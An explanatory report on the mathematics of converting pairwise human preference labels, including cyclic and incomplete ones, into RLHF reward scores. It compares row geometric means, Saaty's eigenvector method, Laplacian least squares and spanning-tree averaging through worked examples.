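# Turning inconsistent and incomplete pairwise human labels into reward scores

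## What are pairwise labels, and what must a reward score do with them?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems, chiefly large language models, on human judgements of their output. People compare two responses to the same prompt and record which is better. Developers then train a reward model to predict those judgements. The reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the reward score. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

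Reward scoring must turn pairwise comparisons into one number per response. The comparisons usually cover only some of the possible pairs. They can also form a cycle, with people preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

In this report, a label is one recorded human judgement on one pair of items. An item is whatever the person compares, and a response is an item that an AI system wrote. A reward score is the single number an item ends up with.

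### Why people compare instead of rating

When people rate items on a scale, say from 1 to 5, instead of comparing them, one person's 4 can be another person's 3. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, point out that a comparison needs no shared scale, which removes some of the bias that an arbitrary scale introduces. They add that most people find it easier to compare films two at a time than to rate twenty of them.

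Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari game players from human comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. They chose comparisons mainly because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. They also ran a version in which the simulator, instead of people, supplied either comparisons or the true scores. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much, but neither format was consistently better on the Atari games. This is some evidence that comparisons help on some tasks even when the rater makes no mistakes. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) cites earlier work in which human annotators agreed more often on comparisons than on absolute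 scores.

A plain comparison does not record how much better the preferred response is. The format also seems to change what people attend to. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected both ratings and rankings of the same responses and found pairs on which the two disagreed. In one case, the annotators who ranked the responses chose the denser one and called the other dull, although the other had the higher rating. Comparisons therefore can't be assumed to match the order that ratings would give.

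A label is also relative in a more basic sense, because the winning response only has to be better than the other one. It may still be wrong, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

### Three forms of label

With a **binary** label, the person picks one of the two. In practice, the interface often offers more options. Christiano and colleagues also let people mark two clips as equally good or say that they could not compare them. They counted an "equal" as half a vote for each clip and left the "cannot compare" answers out of the data. Leaving those answers out creates gaps that are presumably not random, since people found those pairs hard.

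With **graded** labels, the person also says how much better one response is, such as "slightly better", "better" or "much better". Lambert describes a 5-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an 8-point scale, used in early RLHF work on language models, which has no midpoint and so doesn't allow ties. The developers of the 8-point scale still reduced the answers to a binary choice before training on them.

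Nobody knows how far apart grades such as "slightly better" and "much better" are. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of 40,476 human-labelled comparisons, drew its annotators from different vendors. Those who labelled the multilingual part chose "slightly better" more often than the rest, and the paper suggests this may be because the other vendor had trained its annotators to give stronger judgements. The grades do carry information. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) held out one annotator at a time from that dataset and kept only the cases where all the remaining annotators agreed on which response was better. Stronger grades predicted the held-out annotator's choice more reliably, but the paper notes that this does not establish equal steps between the grades.

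In the **ratio** format, the person says how many times better A is than B. Decision analysts have used this format for decades, often with a scale that stops at 9. It provides the most information and requires the most effort from the person. Lambert's survey of RLHF formats does not include it.

### The comparison graph and the table of ratios

The comparison graph has a node for every item and an edge between any two items that somebody compared. With $n$ items there are $n(n-1)/2$ possible edges, so there are 45 for ten items and 4,950 for a hundred. The data are incomplete if at least one of these edges is missing.

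Ratio labels fit into a table whose entry $a_{ij}$ is the extent to which item $i$ is better than item $j$ (Csató and Bozóki, 2026, *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications*). The opposite entry is the reciprocal, $a_{ji} = 1/a_{ij}$, and every diagonal entry is 1. A pair that nobody compared leaves two entries blank.

Suppose each item had a positive weight $w_i$ that explained the table exactly. Then every known entry would be a ratio of weights, $a_{ij} = w_i/w_j$. Taking logarithms (natural ones, throughout) turns this multiplicative table into an additive one. With $b_{ij} = \log a_{ij}$ and $s_i = \log w_i$, the requirement becomes

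$$b_{ij} = s_i - s_j .$$

The $s_i$ are the scores. Reciprocals have become sign changes, $b_{ji} = -b_{ij}$, and products have become sums.

If several people vote on the same pair, their binary labels can be converted to log-odds, the logarithm of wins divided by losses. Eight votes for A and two for B give odds of 4 and log-odds of $\log 4 \approx 1.386$ for A, or $-1.386$ for B. Log-odds can go into the additive table just as log ratios do. Jiang and colleagues list them as one of four ways to fill it, along with average differences of ratings, average log ratios of ratings, and differences in vote share.

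Vote shares don't always give a usable score difference. A pair that splits 10–0 has no finite log-odds, and neither does any pair with only one vote. Vote shares also measure how reliably people choose A, not how strongly they prefer it, so an 8–2 vote doesn't mean the same thing as a judge calling A four times better. If ten people each think A is slightly better, the vote is 10–0. Inferring score differences from vote shares therefore requires an assumption. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the chance of one item beating another depends only on the difference between their scores.

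### What the labels leave open

The requirement $b_{ij} = s_i - s_j$ involves only differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves each difference unchanged, so the old and new scores fit the labels equally well. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) state in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only reward differences are identifiable from pairwise data. A reward score of 3.2 means nothing by itself, so someone has to pick a zero point, and any choice will do. Christiano and colleagues shifted their rewards to an average of zero for this reason. In the multiplicative table, one can likewise multiply all weights by a constant, and the usual conventions set the first weight, or the product of all weights, to 1.

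Multiplying all the scores by a number greater than 1 changes the odds they predict for the votes. A gap of 1.386 between two scores corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, and doubling that gap raises the odds to 16 to 1.

When the comparison graph is split into separate pieces, the scores in each piece can be shifted independently. Suppose people compared A, B and C with one another, and D, E and F with one another, but never compared an item from the first group with one from the second. Adding 5 to the scores of D, E and F alone would then leave the fit to every label unchanged, so the labels do not show whether A is better than D. Csató and Bozóki state that, for two standard scoring methods (log least squares and one based on eigenvalues), the scores are unique up to the choice of zero if and only if the graph is connected. A single comparison between the groups would connect them, but the relative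 scores of items in different groups would then depend on that one label.

In RLHF data, the graph of comparisons is normally disconnected. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so the graph has at least as many separate pieces as there are prompts. A reward model still scores both a poem and a piece of code written for different prompts, but no label compares them, so which one scores higher depends on how the network generalises.

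### Two kinds of consistency

Suppose a person says that A is twice as good as B, B is three times as good as C, and A is five times as good as C. These judgments all fit the order A, B, C, but their ratios are inconsistent, because the first two imply that A is six times as good as C.

Greco, Siraj and Lundy distinguish ordinal from cardinal consistency in *Preference Analysis Using Random Spanning Trees*. Ordinal consistency requires only that the preferences contain no cycle. Labels with a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, are called intransitive. Cardinal consistency means that the ratios multiply correctly, so that $a_{AB} \times a_{BC} = a_{AC}$. It implies ordinal consistency, because two ratios above 1 multiply to a ratio above 1. Ordinal consistency does not imply cardinal consistency. For example, if $a_{AB} = 2$, $a_{BC} = 2$ and $a_{AC} = 3$, there is no cycle, but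 the ratios do not multiply correctly. From here on, "consistent" alone means cardinally consistent, because exact scores require it.

In the additive table the test is a sum. Walk around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A, adding up the log ratios:

$$\log 2 + \log 3 - \log 5 = \log \tfrac{6}{5} \approx 0.182 .$$

If any scores fitted all three labels, the sum would be $(s_A - s_B) + (s_B - s_C) + (s_C - s_A)$, which is always zero. The sum is 0.182, so no scores fit all three.

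The definition in terms of three items is hard to apply when data are missing, because there may be no complete triangle to check. Bozóki and Tsyganok (2017), in *The (logarithmic) least squares optimality of the arithmetic (geometric) mean*, give a version that covers both complete and incomplete data: the data are consistent if the entries sum to zero around every cycle of the comparison graph, however long. This is exactly the condition for scores to exist. We can find them by giving one item the score 0 and following the edges outward, adding or subtracting each entry. Any two routes to the same item give the same score, because together they form a cycle whose entries sum to zero.

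Checking triangles is enough only when every pair has been compared. Jiang and colleagues draw a graph in which every triangle sums to zero but a loop through six items does not. A check of triangles alone would pass this data, even though no scores can fit it.

At the other extreme, a graph without cycles is always consistent, because labels can only add up to the wrong number around a cycle. But the labels may look free of contradiction only because nobody asked about the pair that would have exposed one.

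The same idea exists for votes. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces it to a 1955 proposal by the statistician I. J. Good under the name transitivity of odds. The odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C should equal the odds of A over C. Equivalently, the cycle "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" should be as probable as the reverse cycle.

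### The running example

Three responses to one prompt, A, B and C, go to a vote, with ten votes on each pair.

| Pair | Votes | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 8–2 | 4 | 1.386 |
| B over C | 8–2 | 4 | 1.386 |
| C over A | 6–4 | 1.5 | 0.405 |

The graph is complete, so missing data do not cause the inconsistency. The first two rows require $s_A - s_B = 1.386$ and $s_B - s_C = 1.386$, which add up to $s_A - s_C = 2.773$. The third row requires $s_A - s_C = -0.405$, so no set of scores satisfies all three rows. The log-odds around the cycle sum to 3.178, but they would sum to zero if the rows were consistent. If the vote shares are taken as the true probabilities, the cycle that follows the majorities has probability $0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.384$. The opposite cycle has probability $0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.016$, which is 24 times smaller.

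The votes fail the ordinal test as well as the cardinal one. Even if we ignore the sizes and keep only the order, no scores can match the majorities, because A would have to score above B, B above C and C above A.

To match the first two rows, the third pair would need odds of 16 to 1 for A over C. Ten votes cannot split that way, because 9–1 gives odds of 9 and 10–0 gives no finite odds. So even voters whose true preferences were perfectly consistent would almost never produce a table that passes the test exactly. Some misfit is normal with vote data, so the useful question is how large it is, and in this table it is large.

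### Where the methods come from

Two research traditions deal with tables like this one. Decision analysts ask one person for ratio judgements, typically to weigh the criteria in a choice such as which car to buy or which infrastructure to build. The row geometric mean and the spanning-tree methods come from this tradition. Statisticians start from many binary outcomes, such as votes or game results. Hamilton and colleagues trace the statistical tradition from Thurstone's work in psychology in 1927 and Zermelo's on chess in 1928 to Bradley and Terry, who rediscovered Zermelo's model in 1952. Reward modelling builds on the statistical tradition. Christiano and colleagues fitted their reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, and Liu and colleagues still describe it as one of the most widely used models for reward modelling.

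After taking logarithms, both traditions work with a graph that has a number on each edge. These numbers don't include how much evidence supports them. A vote count has a sample size, unlike one person's judgment of "four times better", but converting it to log-odds discards that information. Votes of 8–2 and 800–200 have the same log-odds, so a method that uses only the log-odds will treat ten votes and a thousand alike.

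## How does the row geometric mean produce scores, and what happens when comparisons are missing?

The simplest way to score a complete table of ratios is to average each row. The row geometric mean gives item $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{n} a_{ij}\Big)^{1/n} .$$

On the log scale, the row geometric mean is an ordinary average, $s_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j b_{ij}$, so an item's score is its average margin over the whole set. The $n$ entries include the diagonal entry (the item's comparison with itself), which is 0.

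In the running example, A's row contains 0 for itself, 1.386 against B, and $-0.405$ against C, which average to 0.327. B loses to A by as much as it beats C, so B gets 0. C gets $-0.327$. The method ranks A first and C last, even though C won the direct vote against A by 6–4.

### Where the formula comes from

No scores fit inconsistent labels exactly, but we can look for the scores that miss by the least. Log least squares measures the miss by squared error and minimises

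$$\sum_{i<j} (b_{ij} - s_i + s_j)^2 .$$

At the minimum the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which means that the errors on each item's comparisons cancel out:

$$\sum_{j \ne i} (b_{ij} - s_i + s_j) = 0 .$$

In a complete table this rearranges to $n s_i - \sum_j s_j = \sum_j b_{ij}$. If we choose the zero point so that the scores sum to zero, the second term vanishes, and dividing by $n$ gives $s_i$ as the average of row $i$. Lundy, Siraj and Greco (2017), in *The mathematical equivalence of the "spanning tree" and row geometric mean preference vectors*, credit this result to Crawford and Williams (1985).

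Choosing squared error implies an assumption about noise. Tran (2011), in *Pairwise ranking*, notes that the row average is the maximum likelihood estimate if the errors in the log ratios are independent and normal with the same variance. This assumption is reasonable for one careful judge but less so for votes, because some pairs get many more votes than others.

In the running example, the fitted log-odds are off by 1.059 on every pair, a third of the 3.178 that the observed log-odds sum to around the cycle. The scores predict odds of 1.39 for A over B, where the voters gave 4, and 1.92 for A over C, where the voters gave 0.67. The three log-odds aren't enough to tell which vote causes the inconsistency, so least squares splits the discrepancy evenly across the pairs.

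### Saaty's eigenvector method

Thomas Saaty built the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a popular method for decisions with several criteria, on a different rule. His weights solve

$$\sum_j a_{ij} w_j = \lambda_{\max} w_i ,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the table. The weights form the principal eigenvector. To find them, start with equal weights, multiply by the table, rescale, and repeat until the weights stop changing. In a consistent table every term $a_{ij}w_j$ equals $w_i$, so $\lambda_{\max} = n$ and the method recovers the true weights. Inconsistency pushes $\lambda_{\max}$ above $n$.

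With three items, the two methods always agree. In the running example $\lambda_{\max}$ is 4.23 instead of 3, but the eigenvector weights have the ratio 1.387 : 1 : 0.721, and the logarithms of those numbers are 0.327, 0 and $-0.327$. From four items on, the methods can disagree as badly as one likes. Tran proved that for any two orders of four or more items, some table makes the eigenvector method produce one order and the row geometric mean the other. This is an existence proof, so it doesn't show how often real tables do this. The journal version of a later paper by Tran, *HodgeRank Is the Limit of Perron Rank*, is more reassuring: with independent random errors, many items and large enough gaps between their scores, the two orders coincide. (HodgeRank is another name for the row geometric mean scores, and Perron Rank for the eigenvector scores.)

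The best-known complaint about the eigenvector method is that its ranking can change when we ask how many times worse each item is instead of how many times better. The change in wording turns every ratio into its reciprocal, so every weight should become its reciprocal too. The row geometric mean meets this requirement because the logarithms only change sign, but the eigenvector method can fail it when there are four or more items. Csató (2024), in *Right-left asymmetry of the eigenvector method*, reprints a four-item example that Johnson, Beine and Wang published in 1979. The "better" wording gives weights of 18.4, 15.2, 43.6 and 22.7 per cent, which rank the fourth item above the first. The "worse" wording gives 20.1, 12.9, 47.7 and 19.3 per cent after inverting the result, which reverses the order of those two items.

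Saaty would have rejected that table as too inconsistent. But Csató also cites a five-item table within Saaty's limit where the two wordings disagree about the best item. He gives another example with two judges whose preferences are exact opposites. Averaging their log ratios gives zero everywhere, so all the items should tie. But the eigenvector method, applied to each judge separately, gives item T more weight than item S both times, so any sensible average of the two results favours T. In a simulation with 18 million random tables of four to nine items, Csató found that the row geometric mean was almost midway between the "better" and "worse" eigenvectors, especially when inconsistency was low.

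Saaty's eigenvector method and the row geometric mean belong to one family. Each method in the family raises every ratio in the table to a power $k$, computes the eigenvector, and takes the $k$-th root of each weight. Saaty's method is the case $k=1$. Tran (2012), in *HodgeRank is the limit of Perron Rank*, proved that the weights approach the row geometric mean as $k$ shrinks to 0. Roughly, this happens because the entry $a_{ij}^k$ is about $1 + k b_{ij}$ for small $k$, so the table is nearly all ones. A table of ones gives every item equal weight, and the small deviations change item $i$'s weight to about $1 + k s_i$, where $s_i$ is the average of $b_{ij}$ across row $i$. The $k$-th root of that weight tends to $e^{s_i}$, the geometric mean of row $i$.

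This matters for graded labels, because $k$ acts as a unit of measurement. Suppose a developer codes "slightly better" as 1 point and "much better" as 2. To use the eigenvector method, the developer must first decide what ratio a point stands for, and Tran's 2011 paper shows that this decision can change the order of the items. With row averages it only multiplies every score by the same number. (Whether "much better" really is twice "slightly better" matters for both methods.)

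### The argument over axioms

Barzilai (1996), in *On the derivation of AHP priorities*, called the geometric mean "the only acceptable solution" and derived it from two axioms. The first requires a method to give the correct weights when a table is consistent, and the second requires that an item's weight not depend on comparisons among the other items. The weights here multiply to 1.

Uniqueness has a short proof. By the independence axiom, item $i$'s weight depends only on row $i$, so it stays the same if we replace the other rows with the entries that make the table consistent, $a_{jk} = a_{ik}/a_{ij}$. In a consistent table, $a_{ij} = w_i/w_j$, and multiplying this over all $j$ gives $w_i^n$, so $w_i$ is the geometric mean of row $i$.

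The result depends almost entirely on the independence axiom, which not everyone who favors the geometric mean accepts. In *A characterization of the Logarithmic Least Squares Method*, Csató (2017) says he is somewhat uncomfortable with the axiom and replaces it with a condition about cycles. For any three items A, B and C, multiplying the ratios of A over B, B over C and C over A by the same number must not change any weight. His motivation comes from sport. If three players each beat the next by the same margin, in a circle, then changing all three margins equally shouldn't affect the ranking. The row geometric mean is again the only method that satisfies both this condition and correctness on consistent tables.

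Multiplying all three odds in the running example by 0.347 illustrates the condition. It turns 4, 4 and 1.5 into 1.387, 1.387 and 0.520, a consistent table with the same scores. Csató concedes that his transformation changes all three comparisons even when only one is wrong, but defends it as reasonable when no one knows which one is wrong. He also says that his theorem shows what follows from the axioms, not that one should accept them. By his account, Fichtner characterised log least squares with four axioms in 1984, then showed in 1986 that replacing one with a rank-preservation axiom yields the eigenvector method.

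In *Decision-Making with the AHP*, Saaty rejects choosing the weights closest to the table. He wants priorities that reproduce themselves when we multiply each item's ratios by its opponents' priorities and add up the results. Only the principal eigenvector has this property. He also argues that closeness to the individual entries is a poor measure of dominance, which includes indirect dominance through chains of other items. Saaty and Hu go further in *Ranking by eigenvector versus other methods in the analytic hierarchy process*, claiming that only the eigenvector gives the correct ranking. *On the extraction of weights from pairwise comparison matrices* describes Saaty's position as very controversial.

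The appeal to indirect dominance is weaker than it looks, because row averages contain indirect comparisons as well. In a complete table,

$$s_A - s_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k (b_{Ak} + b_{kB}) ,$$

which is the average of all the two-step routes from A to B. In the running example, the "routes" through A and B themselves both give the direct value, 1.386, and the route through C gives $-1.792$. Their average is 0.327. Barzilai proved the same for longer chains. So both sides count indirect evidence, but Saaty adds up the products along the chains while the geometric mean averages their logarithms. Barzilai objects that Saaty's way of adding chains already amounts to using the eigenvector, so it can't serve as an independent reason for it.

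Saaty also limits his claim to nearly consistent tables. He would have the person revise the judgements in less consistent ones first. That suits a family choosing a house (his example), but not a finished dataset of votes from many annotators. For labels on AI outputs, the geometric mean seems the better default, mostly because it treats "better" and "worse" alike and doesn't need a unit.

### The trap with missing cells

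When some pairs have no label, it is tempting to average whatever each row contains. Lundy and colleagues show how this goes wrong even when the labels contain no contradiction. Their table has four items and one gap, between items 2 and 3:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| **2** | 1/3 | 1 | – | 2 |
| **3** | 1/2 | – | 1 | 3 |
| **4** | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 |

All the known ratios fit the weights (1, 0.333, 0.5, 0.167). Item 2's row has three known entries with a product of 2/3, so its geometric mean is the cube root, 0.874. Item 3's geometric mean is the cube root of 3/2, or 1.145. The full rows of items 1 and 4 give 2.449 and 0.408. Dividing all four means by the first gives (1, 0.357, 0.467, 0.167), so item 2 comes out too high and item 3 too low.

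This happens because the rows now average over different opponents. With consistent labels, a row average equals the item's score minus the mean score of the items in its row. In a complete table, this mean is the same for every row, so it cancels when one row average is subtracted from another. Here, items 2 and 3 were never compared. Item 3 is stronger, so the mean is too low in item 2's row, which lacks item 3, and too high in item 3's row, which lacks item 2.

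This error can reverse the order of two responses. Suppose four responses P, Q, R and S have true log scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and people compare only P with Q, P with R, and R with S. The labels are consistent and put Q one point above R. Q's filled cells are $0$ (against itself) and $-1$ (against P), which average $-0.5$. R's are $0$ (against itself), $-2$ (against P) and $1$ (against S), which average $-0.33$. R's average is higher because R was also compared with a weaker response, while Q was compared only with the best one. Averaging the filled cells therefore ranks R above Q.

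### The Laplacian system

Log least squares has no such problem, provided that the sum runs only over pairs with labels. The condition at the minimum is the same as before: the errors on each item's comparisons cancel. If $d_i$ is the number of opponents that item $i$ faced, then

$$d_i s_i - \sum_{j \sim i} s_j = \sum_{j \sim i} b_{ij} ,$$

where $j \sim i$ means that the sum covers only those opponents. Dividing by $d_i$ makes the correction easy to see. An item's score is the average, over its opponents, of the opponent's score plus the margin against that opponent. A narrow loss to a strong response can now count for more than a narrow win over a weak one.

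There is one such equation per item. The coefficients on the left form the graph Laplacian, a matrix with each item's number of opponents on the diagonal and $-1$ for each edge of the comparison graph. Bozóki, Fülöp and Rónyai proved in 2010, in a theorem that Bozóki and Tsyganok restate, that the system has exactly one solution once we fix one score at 0, if the graph is connected. In RLHF, where the graph splits up by prompt, one would solve a separate system for each prompt. (Averaging over all spanning trees, the subject of the next section, gives the same scores.)

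For the table with one gap, set $s_1 = 0$. The equations for items 2, 3 and 4 are

$$\begin{aligned} 2s_2 - s_4 &= \log\tfrac13 + \log 2 = -0.405 \\ 2s_3 - s_4 &= \log\tfrac12 + \log 3 = 0.405 \\ 3s_4 - s_2 - s_3 &= \log\tfrac16 + \log\tfrac12 + \log\tfrac13 = -3.584 . \end{aligned}$$

Adding the equations for items 2 and 3 gives $s_2 + s_3 = s_4$. Substituting this into the equation for item 4 leaves $2s_4 = -3.584$, so $s_4 = -1.792$. Then $s_2 = -1.099$ and $s_3 = -0.693$. Exponentiating gives (1, 0.333, 0.5, 0.167), the weights the labels imply.

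Changing the ratio of item 2 over item 4 from 2 to 4 makes the labels inconsistent. The right-hand sides for items 2 and 4 become 0.288 and $-4.277$, and the same steps give weights of (1, 0.432, 0.458, 0.140). Item 2 rises and item 4 falls, but item 3 also falls, from 0.5 to 0.458, although none of its labels changed. This happens because part of the evidence about item 3 is its margin over item 4, which now looks weaker. Barzilai's independence axiom therefore fails for log least squares when cells are missing. That seems unavoidable, because if two items were never compared, only comparisons that involve other items can place them relative to each other.

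### Weighting by the number of labels

So far each pair has counted equally. To change that, let $m_{ij}$ be the number of labels on a pair and minimise

$$\sum_{i<j} m_{ij} (b_{ij} - s_i + s_j)^2 .$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives almost the same system:

$$\Big(\sum_j m_{ij}\Big) s_i - \sum_j m_{ij} s_j = \sum_j m_{ij} b_{ij} .$$

The Laplacian now has label counts where it had ones. A missing pair has $m_{ij} = 0$. If all pairs have the same positive count, the solution is the row average again.

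The weights can change which item ranks first. Suppose the vote for C over A in the running example were 60–40 instead of 6–4, with the other two pairs still at ten votes each. The log-odds are unchanged, so the unweighted method still ranks the items A, B, C. In the weighted fit, each pair's share of the 3.178 discrepancy is inversely proportional to its number of votes, so the two ten-vote pairs take 1.513 each and the 100-vote pair takes 0.151. The scores become $-0.127$ for A, 0 for B and 0.127 for C, which reverses the ranking. The reversal first occurs when the C–A pair has 35 votes, split 21–14.

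Weighting votes by the number of labels is still rough, because a lopsided vote gives noisier log-odds than an even one of the same size. The usual large-sample estimate of the variance is one over the wins plus one over the losses, which is 0.4 for a 5–5 split and 1.11 for a 9–1 split. Weighting the original votes by the inverse of this variance shrinks A's lead over B from 0.327 to 0.194 but keeps the order. No finite weight fixes a 10–0 vote, because its log-odds are infinite.

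### Filling in the gaps

Another approach is to complete the table first and then take row averages. The scores then depend on what goes into the blanks. Entering 1, for "equally good", adds a judgement that nobody made. In the table above, it gives scores of (1, 0.369, 0.452, 0.167), which are even further from the correct ones than those from ignoring the blank. Lundy and colleagues instead fill the blank by multiplying known ratios that link the two items. Item 2 over item 1 is 1/3 and item 1 over item 3 is 2, so item 2 over item 3 should be 2/3. With that entry, the row geometric mean gives exactly the right scores.

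When the labels are inconsistent, different routes give different values. The usual solution is to fill the blanks with the values that make the completed table as consistent as possible. Csató (2023) explains in *How to choose a completion method for pairwise comparison matrices with missing entries* that if we measure inconsistency by squared log error, this is log least squares again, and each blank gets the ratio of the two fitted weights. These values add no error, so they don't change the fit. Filling the blanks this way therefore adds nothing to the Laplacian solution, which we need in order to calculate the values. Filling them to minimise $\lambda_{\max}$ instead extends Saaty's method to incomplete tables.

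A neural network can also predict the missing entries. Koyuncu, Nouri and Providence (2026), in *Machine Learning Model for Sparse PCM Completion*, trained one on the comparison graph and tested it on synthetic tables. Its accuracy was very close to that of plain log least squares. With 5% of pairs known, both methods recovered the ranking almost perfectly, and with 1% both made fairly large errors. These results give little reason to use a neural network instead of log least squares, which requires solving only a linear system.

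Log least squares can misrank items when labels are binary, even if the labels contain no cycles. Csató discusses a set of seven items with 11 comparisons, all of the same strength and free of cycles, so a perfect order exists. Item 1 beats items 2, 6 and 7 and loses to none. Yet solving the Laplacian system puts item 2 above item 1, by 2/49 of the margin that each label stands for. This happens because items 6 and 7 are near the bottom. Each win over them is coded as one step, however large the real gap, so the fit pulls item 1's score down toward one step above theirs. Item 2 was not compared with either, so its score is not pulled down in this way. Anyone who codes single binary labels as margins of fixed size runs this risk. Csató reports that the eigenvector method with its own completion can also break a perfect order.

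Csató's remedy is a completion that he and Ágoston introduced in 2023. It fills the blanks so that the worst inconsistency among any three items is as small as possible, then the next worst, and so on. Csató proves that the final scores never contradict a label if the labels have no cycle and all have the same strength. In that case, an item that beats another also does at least as well as it against every third item in the completed table, so its row average is higher. The proof doesn't cover labels that differ in strength or form a cycle.

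## What does averaging over spanning trees add?

Log least squares fits the scores to all the labels at once and allows each label to be slightly wrong. Spanning-tree averaging uses just enough labels to determine every score, so no label can contradict another. It repeats this for every such set of labels and averages the results.

A spanning tree connects $n$ items using exactly $n-1$ comparisons, with no cycles. Without a cycle, the labels can't contradict each other, so each tree gives one set of scores that fits its $n-1$ labels perfectly. Vitaliy Tsyganok proposed averaging over all the trees in 2000 and compared the method with others in 2010. Tsyganok, Kadenko and colleagues write in *A Method with Feedback for Aggregation of Group Incomplete Pair-wise Comparisons* (2017) that Siraj, Mikhailov and Keane independently rediscovered it in 2012.

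The running example has three trees, because we can leave out any one of the three pairs. With B fixed at 0, they give these scores:

| Labels used | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | 1.386 | 0 | −1.386 | A, B, C |
| A–B and C–A | 1.386 | 0 | 1.792 | C, A, B |
| B–C and C–A | −1.792 | 0 | −1.386 | B, C, A |
| Average | 0.327 | 0 | −0.327 | A, B, C |

The three trees produce three different winners, but their average equals the row averages.

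The number of spanning trees grows very fast with the number of items. By Cayley's theorem, a complete graph of $n$ items has $n^{n-2}$ trees, which is 16 for four items, 1,296 for six and 100 million for ten. Missing pairs reduce the number. The number of trees in an incomplete graph is the determinant of its graph Laplacian after one row and the matching column are deleted.

### Which average to take

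Siraj, Mikhailov and Keane averaged the weights arithmetically. Lundy and colleagues used the geometric mean instead, because the arithmetic mean lacks some properties of the row geometric mean, such as giving reciprocal weights when every ratio in the table is inverted.

In the running example, A is 4, 4 and 1/6 times as good as B under the three trees, and the arithmetic mean of these ratios is 2.72. B is 1/4, 1/4 and 6 times as good as A, with a mean of 2.17. The arithmetic mean therefore makes each item more than twice as good as the other, depending on which one is the unit. The geometric means are 1.387 and 0.721, which are reciprocals, so the choice of unit doesn't matter. They correspond to the averaged scores in the table above.

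### Why the average is the least squares solution

Lundy and colleagues proved that, in a complete table, the geometric mean over all trees always equals the row geometric mean. Their proof relies on symmetry. Every tree contains $n-1$ of the $n(n-1)/2$ edges, and every edge appears equally often, so a given pair A–B is an edge in a share $2/n$ of the trees. In the other trees, a path through other items links A to B. The proof pairs each path of more than two steps with the path that visits the same intermediate items in reverse order. Adding up the log ratios along both paths cancels the middle steps and leaves two routes of two steps each. Each other item $k$ ends up in the middle equally often, so the average over all trees is

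$$s_A - s_B = \frac{2}{n}\, b_{AB} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k \ne A,B} (b_{Ak} + b_{kB}) .$$

This is the same average of two-step routes that the row averages give.

This argument fails when labels are missing, because the reversed path may need an edge that the graph lacks. Bozóki and Tsyganok used a different argument to prove the equivalence for any connected graph. At the least squares solution, the errors $b_{ik} - s_i + s_k$ on each item's labels sum to zero. The average of all the trees' scores satisfies this condition, although a single tree's scores usually don't.

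To see why, take an item $i$ and a tree that leaves out the label between $i$ and $k$. The tree still links $i$ to $k` by a path whose first step goes from $i$ to some item $j$. Adding the edge $i$–$k$ closes a cycle, and removing $i$–$j$ then leaves another spanning tree. In the old tree, the error on the missing label $i$–$k$ is the sum of the log ratios around the cycle. In the new tree, the missing label is $i$–$j$, and its error is the sum around the same cycle in the opposite direction, so the two errors cancel.

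Making the same exchange in the new tree restores the old one, so all the missing labels at item $i$ fall into such pairs. Labels that belong to a tree have no error in that tree. The errors at item $i$ therefore sum to zero over all the trees, so the averaged scores meet the least squares condition.

In the running example, the voters' log-odds for A over B are 1.386, but the tree without A–B puts A 1.792 below B, an error of 3.178. Replacing the edge A–C with A–B gives the tree without A–C. The voters' log-odds for A over C are $-0.405$, but this tree puts A 2.773 above C, an error of $-3.178$. The third tree contains both of A's labels, so it has no error on either.

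### The electric circuit

Bozóki and Tsyganok also connect the theorem to physics by replacing each label with a battery of voltage $b_{ij}$ in series with a resistor, where all the resistors are equal. The electric potentials at the nodes settle at the values that minimise the total power, which is proportional to the sum of squared errors. Kirchhoff's current law requires the currents at each node to sum to zero, which is the condition that the errors cancel. No current flows exactly when the battery voltages sum to zero around every loop, which means the labels are consistent.

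In the running example, the batteries add up to 3.178 volts around the loop. With three one-ohm resistors, the current is 1.059 amperes, which equals the error that least squares leaves on every pair. Cutting any one of the three wires stops the current, and the potentials then equal the scores from one spanning tree.

Bozóki and Tsyganok work through a circuit with four nodes, five labels and eight spanning trees. Five of the trees contain the label between nodes 1 and 2 and use it alone to compare those nodes. The other three use only other labels. The average over the trees therefore gives the direct label a weight of 5/8 in the potential difference between the two nodes, and Kirchhoff's laws give the same weight. In a complete table of ten items, the direct label has a weight of only 2/10 in the difference between two scores, and indirect comparisons account for the rest. The formula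 for row averages contains the same information, but the trees make it easier to see.

### A more general theorem, which covers unequal label counts

The equivalence is a special case of a general fact about least squares. In *A New Identity for the Least-square Solution*, Haghighatshoar, Taghizadeh and Asaei (2015) consider any system with more equations than unknowns. They solve every subset that has as many equations as unknowns exactly, and weight each solution by the squared determinant of the subset's coefficients. The weighted average of these solutions is the least squares solution of the whole system. They present the identity as new, but mathematicians often credit it to Carl Jacobi in the nineteenth century.

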